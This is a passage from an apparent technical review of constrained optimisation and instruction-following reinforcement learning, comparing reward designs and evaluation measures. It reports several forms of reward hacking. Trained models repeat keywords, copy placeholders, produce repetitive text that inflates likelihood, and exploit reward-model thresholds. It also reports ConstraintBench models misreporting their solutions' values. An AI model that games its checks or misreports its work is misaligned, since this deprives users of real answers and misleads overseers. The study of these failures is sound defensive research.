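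The team chose levels of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, so about 48% of replies should have the intended purpose. They fitted a joint surface because the rewards are correlated, and targets from it worked better than turning points found for each reward separately.

To hold a reward at an exact level, the Lagrange multiplier must be able to go negative, so that it pushes the reward down when the average is too high. Moskovitz and colleagues compared this version with three others. Requiring each reward to reach at least its target worked nearly as well, but the intent score drifted above its target. Maximising both rewards subject to upper limits made training less stable and gave worse results. Penalising the squared distance from each target also did worse, partly because the designer still had to choose fixed weights.

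The exact-level and minimum-level versions both scored higher in evaluation than ordinary PPO with a KL limit. PPO had ten runs to tune its reward weights, the same number that the new method used to find its targets. When training ran three times as long, holding the rewards at their targets was also more stable.

The targets had to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10% lower sped up early progress but lowered the final score. Setting them 10% higher pushed the rewards past their useful range, and the final score was also lower.

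Another version searched for the targets during a single training run. It trained towards one pair of targets, measured the evaluation score, and used that score to choose the next pair. This greatly reduced the total training needed. The paper cautions that few pairs of targets were attainable in this task, so the search had a moderate chance of starting near a good one.

Every version depends on a trusted evaluator, because a designer cannot tell from the rewards alone where the true score begins to fall. A designer with a hard constraint should also use feasible outputs to find that point, because a level found on unrestricted replies may be too high or too low for replies that pass the checker.

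Dai and colleagues repeated the test with a single learned reward model. They ran PPO several times without a KL penalty, noted the proxy reward at which the gold score began to fall in each run, and used the most conservative of these values as the target. Training kept the proxy reward near the target, but the gold score continued to change and reply length varied unpredictably.

The true value can change while the proxy score stays constant. For example, a model can average a proxy score of 5 by giving useful answers or by padding weak ones, and training can move it from the first to the second without crossing the cap. Keeping the trained model close to the initial model should make this less likely, but it doesn't rule it out.

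The re-test is limited because the team was evaluating a competitor to its own method and changed how training bounded the multiplier. Different tuning might have made training steadier, but the proxy score would still not have been enough to identify the true score.

### Improving mediocre feasible designs

Some hard constraints fix part of the design. For example, an engineer balancing the load on mobile phone base stations may be unable to change the antenna tilt or transmission power. These constraints are easy to enforce, because the search never updates the fixed values. But the dataset may contain few designs with those values, and the ones it does contain are often mediocre.

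*ROMO* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2023) argues that conservative proxies can fail in this situation. A gradient search may have to pass through unfamiliar designs to get from a mediocre design to a good one. If the proxy gives all of these unfamiliar designs low scores, the search stops at a false peak, even when the best design lies within the data.

ROMO (retrieval-enhanced offline model-based optimisation) looks up similar designs before making a prediction. It sets aside part of the dataset as a retrieval pool, finds the most similar designs, and applies the same weights to the designs and their measured scores. The weights sum to one, but some can be negative, so the combination can extend beyond the retrieved designs. For instance, if designs at 1 and 2 score 10 and 12, weights of −1 and 2 give a reference score of 14 for a design at 3.

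One network receives the new design and this reference information. Using its gradient directly works badly because the retrieved score dominates the prediction, leaving little signal about how to change the design. ROMO therefore trains a second network that receives only the design. Training aligns the two networks' predictions and discourages the design-only network from giving higher scores on average.

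Chen and colleagues tested ROMO on Hartmann, a function of three variables with several peaks, where the search could change only two of the variables. They removed the 1,000 highest-scoring points from the data and started the search from poor designs. They also tested it on a base-station task, where the search could adjust 36 of 138 inputs. The table shows average scores for both tasks and the best score for the base stations.

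| Method | Hartmann, mean | Base stations, mean | Base stations, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting designs | 0.12 | 82.0 | 83.5 |
| Gradient ascent on an ordinary proxy | 1.00 | 93.2 | 101.0 |
| Conservative models | 1.13 | 92.2 | 98.6 |
| Retrieval network alone | 1.14 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| ROMO | 1.82 | 94.4 | 99.4 |

ROMO had a large advantage on Hartmann. On the base stations, its mean result was ahead by about one standard deviation, but ordinary gradient ascent found the best single design.

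ROMO did less well in the comparison by Yao and colleagues, where it had the worst average rank of the 16 methods when each could submit 128 designs. Most of those tasks let the search change the whole design, which ROMO was not built for. The exception was choosing a dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for a patient whose characteristics were fixed. With one submission, ROMO scored −0.71, conservative models 0.72 and plain gradient ascent 0.86, but the results varied greatly between runs.

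### When feasible outputs lie far from the data

If the checker accepts only outputs for which the proxy had little training data, a rule to stay feasible can conflict with a rule to stay near the training data.

A KL limit conflicts with the feasibility constraint when it is smaller than log(1/Z), the KL divergence produced by filtering out infeasible outputs when a fraction Z is feasible beforehand. If Z is 1%, this divergence is 4.6 nats, so under a limit of 4 nats no generator can produce only feasible outputs. At most about 93% of its outputs could be feasible, and reaching that share would use the entire limit, leaving no room to select for quality.

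A limit of 10 nats removes the conflict but leaves 5.4 nats for raising the proxy score. Choosing the best of 600 feasible outputs uses about the same amount, so the optimiser has plenty of opportunity to find the proxy's errors.

A KL penalty obscures how rare feasible outputs are, because it selects the same trade-off within F whether they are common or one in a million. Every generator that produces only feasible outputs has the same extra term, log(1/Z), in its KL divergence from the reference, where Z is the probability that the reference produces a feasible output. This term has no effect on which of these generators is best. Measuring the divergence from the reference restricted to F selects the same trade-off. The restricted reference is a sensible starting point for the optimiser, but it provides no evidence that the proxy is accurate on feasible outputs.

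Support limits conflict with hard constraints when every feasible output contains something unsupported. For example, if a reply must use a language missing from the reward model's training data, BSPO may assign every acceptable reply the minimum value. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that an unfamiliar prompt may have no reply within the reward model's training distribution.

Three invented feasible designs show how narrow the range of useful limits can be.

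| Design | Distance from data | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 15 | 1 |

A distance limit below 3 rules out every design. A limit of 3 selects design 1, and a limit of 4 selects design 2. At 6 or above, the proxy selects design 3 and the true value drops to 1. The designer can see the distances and proxy scores but cannot tell from them where to set the limit.

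Yao and colleagues observed a similar pattern when they replaced their adaptive multiplier with fixed settings from 0, which left out the critic, to 1, which used only the critic. With one submission per task, the average ranks among the six versions were 4.5 at 0, 3.9 at 0.2, 3.6 at 0.5, 2.4 at 0.8 and 4.8 at 1. The adaptive version had the best average rank, 1.9. No fixed setting was best on every task. Using only the critic gave the best result on the protein task but by far the worst on Branin.

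Adapting the limit helps only if an acceptable setting exists, and one may not. Lyu and colleagues concluded that a fixed dataset may lie too far from the best designs.

### New evaluations, early stopping and abstention

The most direct remedy is to evaluate some feasible outputs with the true objective and refit the proxy. The designer should include outputs with high proxy scores, since optimisation will select these, and some random feasible ones to measure the proxy's general accuracy in F. After refitting, the designer needs to run the search again, because the new proxy will have different errors.

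Even without refitting, true evaluations can correct a poor ranking. In the molecule task, the search without a critic scored −52.5 on average when Yao and colleagues evaluated only its top design. When they evaluated its top 128 and kept the best, it scored 135.3, compared with 122.1 for the search with a critic. A designer who can run many evaluations may therefore prefer a looser limit, as long as failed designs do no harm.

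If there are only enough evaluations to monitor progress, the designer can stop optimising when the true score of feasible outputs begins to fall. Detecting a drop as small as 0.1 standard deviations, at a threshold of two standard errors, takes about 800 independent evaluations at each of the two points in training being compared. Comparing replies to the same prompts can reduce that number. Stopping early also leaves the generator less trained to satisfy the constraint, so the final checker is still needed.

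Sometimes the best choice is to return no new output. Suppose the designer already has a feasible design with a known value of 5 and subtracts 2 from the proxy score for each unit of distance from the data. Designs 1, 2 and 3 then have cautious estimates of 1, 1 and 3. None exceeds 5, so the designer keeps the existing design. The designer misses design 2, worth 7, but avoids design 3, worth 1. If the designer subtracted only 1 per unit, design 3 would have an estimate of 9 and the designer would choose it.

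## Combining constraint checkers with reward models in language-model training

A short program can check whether a reply has the required length, keywords or format. Yoon and colleagues found that a language model trained only on such checks may stop answering the request. Developers have therefore added a second score for quality, usually from a learned model, but training may also raise that score without improving the replies.

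### Training on the checker alone

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues describe the basic method in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. They took ordinary requests from a public dataset and appended up to six constraints to each, using a list of conflicts to avoid contradictory combinations. The constraints came from 29 new templates and the 25 templates of IFEval, an older benchmark. Training excluded the 58 constraints in IFBench, so IFBench tests whether the trained model can also follow unfamiliar constraints.

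The training algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of replies to each request, and the algorithm compares each reply's reward r with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely.

The team started from Tülu-3-8B-DPO, an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on preference pairs. The table shows its scores before further training, after training on the checker alone, and after training with the gated reward described below. AlpacaEval 2 uses a judge model to compare replies to general requests.

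| Benchmark | Before | Checker only | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

Training with only the checker greatly improved compliance, but the AlpacaEval 2 score fell by 12.2 points. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one to two points, so the decline was mostly in open-ended answers. In one example, a user asked what price reduction would maximise a flower shop's profit, and required at least 972 words and several keywords. The over-trained model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never attempted the problem.

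Yoon and colleagues compared replies to the same prompts before and after training in all five of their model configurations. Quality fell by 2.05 points on the 10-point scale where the original model had failed the checker and the trained model passed, and by 1.26 points where both passed. The difficulty of meeting the rule therefore doesn't explain all of the loss, because in the second group the original model had already met the rule with a better reply. For example, when asked to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times, the trained model replied only "config".

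### Adding and gating

The simplest remedy is to add a reward model's score S to the checker's reward V. Pyatkin and colleagues instead use S as a condition. Their final reward F is

F = V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7

F = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7

F = V if V ≤ 0.

S comes from a reward model trained on preferences, and 7 is roughly its average score over a large set of replies.

The next table applies several reward rules to four invented replies to a request with one constraint. The reward model overrates reply 4, which is no better than reply 2. The rules in the last two columns turn the score into a second pass-or-fail test, S > 7; one requires both tests to pass, and the other averages their results.

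| Reply | Meets the rule | S | V + S | Gated | Both required | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Useful answer | No | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2. List of keywords | Yes | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3. Useful answer | Yes | 8 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Overrated padding | Yes | 15 | 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Under the sum, reply 1 scores higher than reply 3 even though reply 1 breaks the rule. A larger weight on V would reverse the order, but the designer would have to choose that weight, as with any other penalty. The gate needs no such weight here because it ignores S when a reply breaks the rule.

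The gate also ignores how far S exceeds 7. Under the sum, reply 4 would earn 7 points more than reply 3. Under the gate the two tie, so there is no incentive to push the score from 8 to 15, but also none to avoid reply 4.

In the experiment, the gated reward recovered 10.3 of the 12.2 points lost on AlpacaEval 2, but kept 5.0 of the 11.1 points gained on IFEval and 4.5 of the 19.1 gained on IFBench. Shorter training may partly explain the smaller gains. Pyatkin and colleagues report results for the gated model after 1,100 steps with 8 replies per request, whereas their usual set-up ran for about 2,000 steps with 16.

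The gate leaves reward-model errors near the threshold open to exploitation. A poor reply that the reward model scores at 7.1 earns 2, while a good one at 6.9 earns 0.5. The pressure to exploit these errors grows as training succeeds, because once all eight replies in a group meet the constraint, V is the same for each and the reward model alone determines which ones training reinforces. A single threshold also doesn't suit every request equally well. If every compliant reply to a difficult request scores below 7, the gate cannot distinguish a serious attempt from a list of keywords.

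Pyatkin and colleagues' reward has a further problem when a request has several constraints. It adds up the constraints that the reply meets, so V is positive even if the reply meets only one. With two equally weighted constraints, a reply that meets only one but scores above 7 would earn 2, while a reply that meets both but scores below 7 would earn 1.5, so training would favour the infeasible reply. Applying the bonus only when the reply meets every constraint would prevent this.

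### Judges as additional checkers

In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) give a reply a reward of 1 only if it passes all the programmed checks, satisfies a judge model on criteria such as style, and passes an intent check, in which the judge infers what the user wanted and decides whether the reply provides it. Otherwise the reward is 0. They illustrate the weakness of programmed checks with a user who asks for a blog title in double angle brackets. A program that looks only for the brackets will accept the placeholder "<<title>>".

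To measure shortcuts, the team wrote requests that tempt a model to take them, and programs called "trip wires" that detect copied placeholders, dummy list entries and trivial repetition. The intent check reduced the share of these requests on which the model took a shortcut from 14.53% to 7.60%. The trip wires are not part of the reward, so training gives the model no incentive to evade them, but they detect only the patterns the team anticipated.

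Guo and colleagues argue that earlier remedies, including the reward-model bonus, only trade instruction following against general ability, whereas the intent check addresses the cause. The intent check is more relevant than a general preference score, but it is still a learned model inside the reward. The same judge also assesses both style and intent, so one error could affect both tests.

In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) average the results of the two kinds of check, each of which is 0 or 1. Code checks whether a reply meets all the constraints on length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judges whether it meets all the others, such as those on style and content. A reply that passes only one of the checks scores 0.5, whichever one it passes (see the last column of the table). Multiplying the results, which they mention as an option, would give such a reply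 0.

They also tested how much each part contributed. Starting from Tülu 3 SFT, an earlier version of the model above that had no preference training, the full method raised the IFEval score from 68.4 to 84.5, compared with 81.7 when QwQ-32B judged every constraint, including those that code could check. Rewards grew more during training with the judge alone than with code alone, possibly because the judge was "easier to fit or hack". A separate test supports using code for exact rules. When one of two replies broke only rules on length, format or keywords, code identified the better reply in 60.6% of cases and QwQ-32B in 31.5%.

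General quality did not collapse under this method. On AlpacaEval 2, Tülu 3 SFT improved from 7.9 to 22.0, and a second model, already trained to reason, fell from 16.6 to 15.5. The improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Tülu 3 SFT started far below the preference-trained model that Pyatkin and colleagues used and had more to gain from any sensible training. The ablations cover only instruction-following benchmarks, so they do not show whether using the judge preserved general quality.

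Judging every reply is also slow. With QwQ-32B, computing the rewards took about 180 seconds per batch, roughly 80% of the training time. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on QwQ-32B's assessments cut the time per batch to 120 seconds on one graphics processor instead of eight, with an IFEval score of 80.0. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) replaces the judge with a small classifier trained without human labels. The method assumes that a reply written with a constraint in the instruction meets that constraint better than a reply written without it. The labels agreed closely with human annotation, but the assumption fails when the model ignores the constraint.

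### A likelihood range instead of a judge

Yoon and colleagues avoid a judge in training by using the original language model as a measure of whether the reply answers the request. For a request x, constraint c and reply y, Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) × p(y | x).

The checker covers the first factor, whether the reply meets the constraint. A checker-only reward leaves out the second factor, how likely the reply would be as an answer to the request alone. To estimate this, the team gives the original model the request without the constraint and averages the log-probabilities it assigns to the reply's tokens. A bare list of keywords scores low because the model would rarely answer an ordinary question that way.

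Adding this likelihood directly to the reward caused a different failure. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, began to write long, repetitive replies. The average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 71% to 18%. Once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model can easily predict the next repetition, so each one raises the average log-probability without adding content. Because the reward used likelihood as a proxy for quality, training favoured this repetition.

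The team's method, CALIF (calibrated likelihood for instruction following), therefore sets a floor and a ceiling for each request. Before training, the original model writes one reply to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. Scoring both as answers to the request alone gives average log-probabilities ℓ₀ for the constrained reply and ℓ₁ for the unconstrained one. In the table, ℓ is the same measure for a new reply during training, and V is the fraction of constraints that reply meets.

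| Likelihood of the new reply | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ < ℓ₀ | V | It may answer the request less well than the original model did under the same constraints |
| ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁ | V + 0.1, if V > 0 | It looks like a normal answer |
| ℓ > ℓ₁ | 0 | It may be repetitive or otherwise too predictable |

If ℓ₀ happens to be above ℓ₁, the reward is V up to ℓ₁ and 0 beyond it.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, even a bonus of 0.1 has a strong effect once every reply meets the constraints. If half of the replies in a group receive 1.1 and half receive 1, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half had passed the checker and half had failed.

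Across the five configurations, CALIF raised average constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64 and quality from 4.51 to 4.59. Checker-only training raised constraint satisfaction to 44.93 but lowered quality to 2.96, so CALIF preserved quality but achieved less than half the gain in constraint satisfaction. The results for Qwen3-1.7B show what each bound contributes.

| Training reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Tokens per reply |
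|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checker only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checker plus likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without floor | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without ceiling | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

The model returned to very short replies that pass the checker when the floor was removed, and its replies became longer and worse without the ceiling. A stronger KL penalty did not replace the two bounds. When Yoon and colleagues trained with the checker alone and made the penalty strong enough to restore the original quality, constraint satisfaction reached only 23.00.

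CALIF depends on the original model answering the request well. A better answer that exceeds the ceiling earns nothing. A reply with a bad passage can also still average within the range. Suppose the range is −1.5 to −1.0, and a reply has a 20-token keyword list averaging −6 and 180 tokens of predictable filler averaging −0.9. The reply averages −1.41 overall, so it earns the bonus. The experiments show no sign of this on a large scale, since CALIF's replies were about as varied as the original model's.

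The evidence on quality comes from model judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rated the replies in the main experiments. It also compared CALIF's replies directly with the checker-only replies, choosing CALIF's in 1,065 of 1,500 comparisons and the checker-only reply in 222. Both results may reflect the same biases in the judge. If judges favour text that is typical of language models, they will favour the text that the likelihood floor selects. However, CALIF never trains on a judge's score, so its training does not directly reward exploiting a judge.

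The team also tested a version that replaced the likelihood bonus with a bonus for exceeding a judge's average score. For Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode, this version with a stronger judge scored higher than CALIF on quality (5.32 versus 4.95) but lower on constraint satisfaction (41.00 versus 43.33). The judge used the same prompt in training that GPT-5.6 Sol used in the evaluation, which probably favoured this version on quality.

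### Training in stages

Developers can also train for the two goals one after the other. *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains first on constraints that need judgement, such as tone, and then on those that code can check. In the first stage, each instruction has one preferred reply and three rejected ones. The rejected replies answer versions of the instruction with half of the judgement-based constraints removed, all of them removed, or their meaning reversed. The second stage uses GRPO, and the reward is the fraction of code-checkable constraints that a reply meets.

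Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 87.0 on IFEval and 44.2 on IFBench when trained in this order, compared with 84.5 and 41.1 when the team applied the same two algorithms to all constraints together. The differences are modest, and each result comes from a single run. The team used IFEval to choose which version of the model to keep, so that score is probably somewhat inflated.

Hong and colleagues report a much larger advantage over VERIF on IFBench, 50.3 against 23.5, with both methods starting from Tülu 3 SFT. However, the methods used different training data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of staging.

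The second stage's reward doesn't measure whether the model still answers the request. Scores on MT-Bench, which rates conversation on a 10-point scale, rose from 6.3 to 7.1 for Tülu 3 SFT and from 7.4 to 7.5 for the Qwen model. These scores compare the model before the first stage and after the second, so a gain in the first stage could hide a loss in the second.

Other results suggest that staging alone does little to prevent a loss of quality. Pyatkin and colleagues' model had already been through preference training when they trained it on the checker, but its AlpacaEval 2 score still fell by 12.2 points. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of published OLMo 3 models, each before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning that included checkable instructions among other tasks. Constraint satisfaction rose and judged quality fell in all three pairs.

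### Partial credit or all-or-nothing rewards

When a request has several constraints, the developer must also decide how to reward replies that meet only some of them. An all-or-nothing reward matches the real requirement, since a reply that meets only two of three hard constraints is infeasible. But fully compliant replies may be rare. When Pyatkin and colleagues gave five existing models requests with up to five constraints, the models met all of them in only 6% to 26% of cases. If 1% of replies to a request are fully compliant, 92% of groups of eight replies contain none. Under an all-or-nothing reward, every reply in such a group earns zero, so the model learns nothing from the group.

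Partial credit provides a signal more often, but the model may learn only the easier constraints. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain this with a simplified policy in which each output's score before normalisation changes at the rate

probability of the output × (its reward − average reward).

Suppose that 69% of replies meet neither of two constraints, 30% meet only the easier one and 1% meet both, and that each group is treated as a single output. If each constraint met earns half a point, the average reward is 0.16. Each group's score changes at a rate equal to its share of replies times the difference between its reward and the average. The rate is 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102 for replies that meet only the easier constraint and 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084, about 12 times slower, for those that meet both. As the policy concentrates on the easier constraint,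 the average reward approaches 0.5 and learning nearly stops. With an all-or-nothing reward, only the score of the fully compliant replies rises.

Shang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B on requests with pairs of IFBench constraints. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When it initially met both about equally often, both rewards tended to work. However, the model learned some unequal pairs quickly with partial credit and failed to learn them with the all-or-nothing reward. Shang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which developers started with partial credit and later switched to the stricter reward, which helped when almost no outputs were fully correct at first.

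*Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) makes failed replies usable for training by changing the instruction. If a reply meets two of three constraints, the method deletes the third from the instruction and treats the reply as a success on the shorter one. The model therefore never gets credit for breaking a constraint in the instruction it trains on. However, replay alone teaches the model nothing about a constraint that every reply breaks.

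Training does not remove the need to check each reply. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) modifies GRPO to keep a useful training signal when compliant replies are rare. In its experiments, every method did worse as the number of constraints grew. With five constraints, the modified method met all of them about 20% of the time, compared with about 12% for ordinary GRPO. A developer who cannot accept a violation would still have to reject most replies and sample again, or use constrained decoding where the constraints allow it.

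## How the methods are evaluated

The compliance rates of ordinary and modified GRPO do not measure the quality of the compliant replies. Researchers comparing constraint-handling methods need several measures, because a method can improve on one while its outputs get worse.

### What each measure misses

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible share before repair | How often the generator obeys the rules unaided | Whether the outputs are useful or varied |
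| Feasible share after repair | Whether the repair rule works | How much quality the repair cost |
| Size of violation | How far infeasible outputs are from obeying the rules | Whether they are easy to repair |
| True score of feasible outputs | Quality | How many outputs failed |
| Proxy score minus true score | How much the proxy overrates the outputs | Whether the outputs are improving |
| Repair or intervention rate | How much the generator relies on the safeguard | Whether the generator does its task |
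| Calls to the checker and oracle | Part of the cost | Computation and tuning |

A correct repair rule brings the feasible share to 100% whatever the generator produces, so only the share before repair reflects the generator. A generator that returns the same feasible sequence 1,000 times still scores 100% before repair, so Chen and colleagues also report the percentage of sequences that are unique. Similarly, a method can reduce its false-veto rate to zero by accepting everything, and a robot can reduce its intervention rate to zero by never moving.

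Counts of violations depend heavily on how the rules are written. In *ConstraintBench*, Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026) found 4,314 violations in 1,200 answers that language models gave to planning and scheduling problems. Project planning accounted for a tenth of the problems but a third of the violations, mainly because the models kept allowing too little time for each task. Facility location produced only 79, mostly because the models exceeded budgets, often by a small margin.

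The gap between proxy and true score is most informative when researchers plot both scores as optimisation proceeds. In the earlier invented example, the proxy overrates the designs at distances 3, 4 and 6 from the data by 1, 2 and 14 respectively. The gap doubles from the first design to the second, yet the true value rises from 6 to 7, so a growing gap is not in itself a reason to stop. Researchers can measure the gap only where a true value exists, which for proteins means on feasible outputs.

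If a benchmark's optimum is known, researchers can calculate regret, which is the optimum's value minus the value of the best output found. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that regret is hard to calculate outside simple test problems, and that constrained problems need adapted measures.

### How the treatment of failures reverses a ranking

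Suppose 40% of method P's outputs are feasible, and those have an average true score of 0.9. All of method R's outputs are feasible, but their average is 0.5. Which method is better depends on the value given to P's infeasible outputs.

| Treatment of infeasible outputs | P | R |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out of the average | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Count them as zero | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Replace them with an existing design worth 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
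| Allow one more attempt, then count a second failure as zero | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The two methods tie if a failure is worth about 0.23. Evaluators should base this value on what happens after a failure in the application. An engineer who would go back to an existing design should use that design's value. A developer with a fast, exact checker can draw again, which favours P. If a violation would go unnoticed and do harm, its value should be negative.

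ConstraintBench contains a real reversal of this kind. Tso and colleagues gave six leading language models of early 2026 the same 200 problems from ten fields, including vehicle routing and staff scheduling. A conventional solver had already found a proven optimal solution to each problem. A program then checked the models' answers against every constraint and recalculated the objective. The team measured quality as 100% minus the percentage gap from the optimum, averaged over feasible answers only. An answer counted as optimal if it was feasible and within 0.1% of the solver's value.

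In the table, the column that counts failures as zero is the feasible share multiplied by the average quality.

| Model | Feasible | Quality, feasible answers only | Quality, failures as zero | Feasible and optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 65.0% | 95.2% | 61.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.0% | 93.8% | 60.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.5% | 94.0% | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 96.0% | 47.0% | 21.5% |
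| o4-mini | 50.5% | 89.0% | 44.9% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44.5% | 94.8% | 42.2% | 8.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on quality when only feasible answers are counted, but drops to fourth when failures count as zero. The same change moves Gemini 3 Pro Preview from third to last.

The averages over feasible answers also cover different problems for different models. GPT-5.2 found feasible routes for 80% of the vehicle-routing problems and Claude Opus 4.6 for 10%. Feasible answers to these problems were typically about 10% worse than the optimum, so they lowered GPT-5.2's average more than Claude Opus 4.6's. Comparing two models only on problems where both found feasible answers would avoid this.

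Tso and colleagues also counted missing answers as infeasible. Claude Opus 4.6 had 13 of these, probably because it used up its output limit on reasoning. If they were excluded, its feasible share would be 52.4%, still well below GPT-5.2's.

The results also depend on how close to the optimum an answer must be to count as optimal. In facility location, 85% of answers were feasible, but none came within 0.1% of the optimum. Widening the tolerance from 0.1% to 5% would raise the share of all answers counted as both feasible and optimal from 17.1% to 38.1%.

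ConstraintBench tests whether a model can solve a fully specified problem. The objective is exact, and nothing searches against a learned proxy, so the results provide no evidence about exploitation. They do show that a model's own report of its solution's value would be an unreliable proxy, because the models misreported this value on 10% to 17% of the problems.

### Ehrlich functions

The artificial protein problem from the earlier examples is an Ehrlich function, a type of function that Stanton and colleagues named after the immunologist Paul Ehrlich. To create one, a program first generates a table of which letters may follow which. A sequence is feasible if it contains no forbidden pair of neighbouring letters. Every letter may follow itself, and every letter can be reached from every other through a series of permitted pairs.

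The objective rewards motifs, which are patterns of letters at set distances from each other. They stand for the features that let an antibody bind to its target. If there are c motifs, the score is

f(x) = h₁(x) × h₂(x) × … × h_c(x) if x is feasible

f(x) = −∞ otherwise,

where each h measures how much of one motif the sequence contains, at whichever position matches best. For a motif of k letters,

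h(x) = ⌊matching letters × q / k⌋ / q.

The brackets mean rounding down, and q sets the number of steps of partial credit. Suppose there are two motifs of four letters, and a feasible sequence contains three letters of one and two of the other. With q = 4, the score is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. With q = 2, credit comes in steps of two letters, so each motif counts as half complete and the score is 0.25. With q = 1, only complete motifs count, so the score is zero.

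The function multiplies the motif scores, so the effect of changing one letter depends on the rest of the sequence. With four half-complete motifs, the score is 0.0625, and completing each motif doubles it until it reaches 1.

The maximum is always 1, and the construction guarantees that some feasible sequence reaches it. The program draws a short feasible sequence, such as ADBC, and cuts it into motifs, here A–D and B–C. It then spreads out the letters of each motif, for example by placing D three positions after A and C two positions after B. A letter may always follow itself, so repeated letters can fill the gaps, which makes AAADBBCC an optimal solution.

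Stanton and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to see what makes these functions difficult. Longer motifs and more of them made the problem harder, but q had the strongest effect. On 256-letter sequences with four eight-letter motifs, performance worsened considerably when q fell from 8 to 4, and collapsed at 2. When q is 2, up to four specific letters may have to change before the score rises, but the algorithm typically changed only one or two at a time.

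Tuning could help, but the team used more than 200 billion evaluations to test 512 combinations of settings. They acknowledge that real projects have little or no budget for tuning on the problem itself. With an unlimited supply of similar functions, researchers can instead tune a method on some and test it on others.

Ehrlich functions leave out measurement noise, competing objectives and uncontrolled experimental conditions. Stanton and colleagues argue that these factors do not fundamentally change the search problem. But noise does matter for exploitation. Without it, the output with the highest measured score is truly the best of those measured, so the measurements introduce no optimiser's curse.

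The feasibility rule is also much simpler than protein expression. It depends only on neighbouring letters, and a dynamic programme can find the closest feasible sequence in one pass. Repair may therefore look easier in this benchmark than it would be in a laboratory. The benchmark function is the true objective, so a search that calls it directly cannot exploit a proxy. To study exploitation, researchers have to fit a model to some of the function's values and optimise that model.

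### Language models against a specialised optimiser

Chen and colleagues used Ehrlich functions to compare language models with LaMBO-2, an optimiser designed for protein sequences, and with a genetic algorithm. Their own method, LLOME, trains a language model in up to ten rounds:

1. Train the model on sequences that the Ehrlich function has already scored.
2. Let it modify the best of them repeatedly, without calling the function.
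3. Select 2,000 new sequences to which the model assigns a high probability.
4. Score them with the function and add them to the data.

All methods started from the same data, which a genetic algorithm had collected with 10,000 evaluations. LaMBO-2 also had 2,000 evaluations per round. It trains a single network in which one branch generates sequences and others guide it by predicting each sequence's score and feasibility.

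The team tested three ways of training LLOME's language model: ordinary supervised training, direct preference optimisation and their own MargE loss, which rewards an output according to how much it improves on the sequence it started from. The function gives infeasible sequences a value of minus infinity, which would have made some of these improvements infinite, so the team scored infeasible sequences as zero during training.

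The methods performed about equally on the easiest and hardest of the four functions, finding the optimum quickly on the easiest and making almost no progress on the hardest. The other two functions both used a 32-letter alphabet and four motifs of four letters each, but differed in sequence length. LLOME with MargE had the lowest regret at length 32, and LaMBO-2 had the lowest at length 128.

On the function with length 32, LaMBO-2 produced the most varied sequences and the highest share of feasible ones, but LLOME with MargE had lower regret. The feasible share fell at first for LaMBO-2 and for LLOME with supervised training or MargE, then recovered as they learned the constraints. LLOME with direct preference optimisation produced more infeasible sequences over successive rounds. When the two better versions of LLOME changed more than 30% of the letters in a sequence, the result had less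 than a 20% chance of being feasible.

LLOME's selection step also provides some evidence about proxy errors, because it uses the model's own probability in place of the true score. Compared with selection by the true score, this picked good sequences but often missed the best ones. Among sequences to which the supervised and MargE models assigned a probability above 0.7, the more likely ones tended to have lower rewards.

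LLOME and LaMBO-2 were given the same number of evaluations but did not use the same amount of compute. LLOME's language model had 2.8 billion parameters, about 9,000 times as many as LaMBO-2. The team also tuned the methods on the length-32 function and used the same settings for the other functions, although they describe LaMBO-2 as needing separate tuning for each one. LLOME's advantage appeared on the function used for tuning, and LaMBO-2 might have done better on the others if it had been tuned for them.

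In a separate test in January 2025, the team gave two general-purpose models a full description of the length-32 function and sampled eight answers from each. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking found an optimal sequence, while o1's best answer scored 0.0625. Most answers were infeasible or scored close to zero. Reporting only the best answer would hide this, although that may not matter to a designer who can check all eight.

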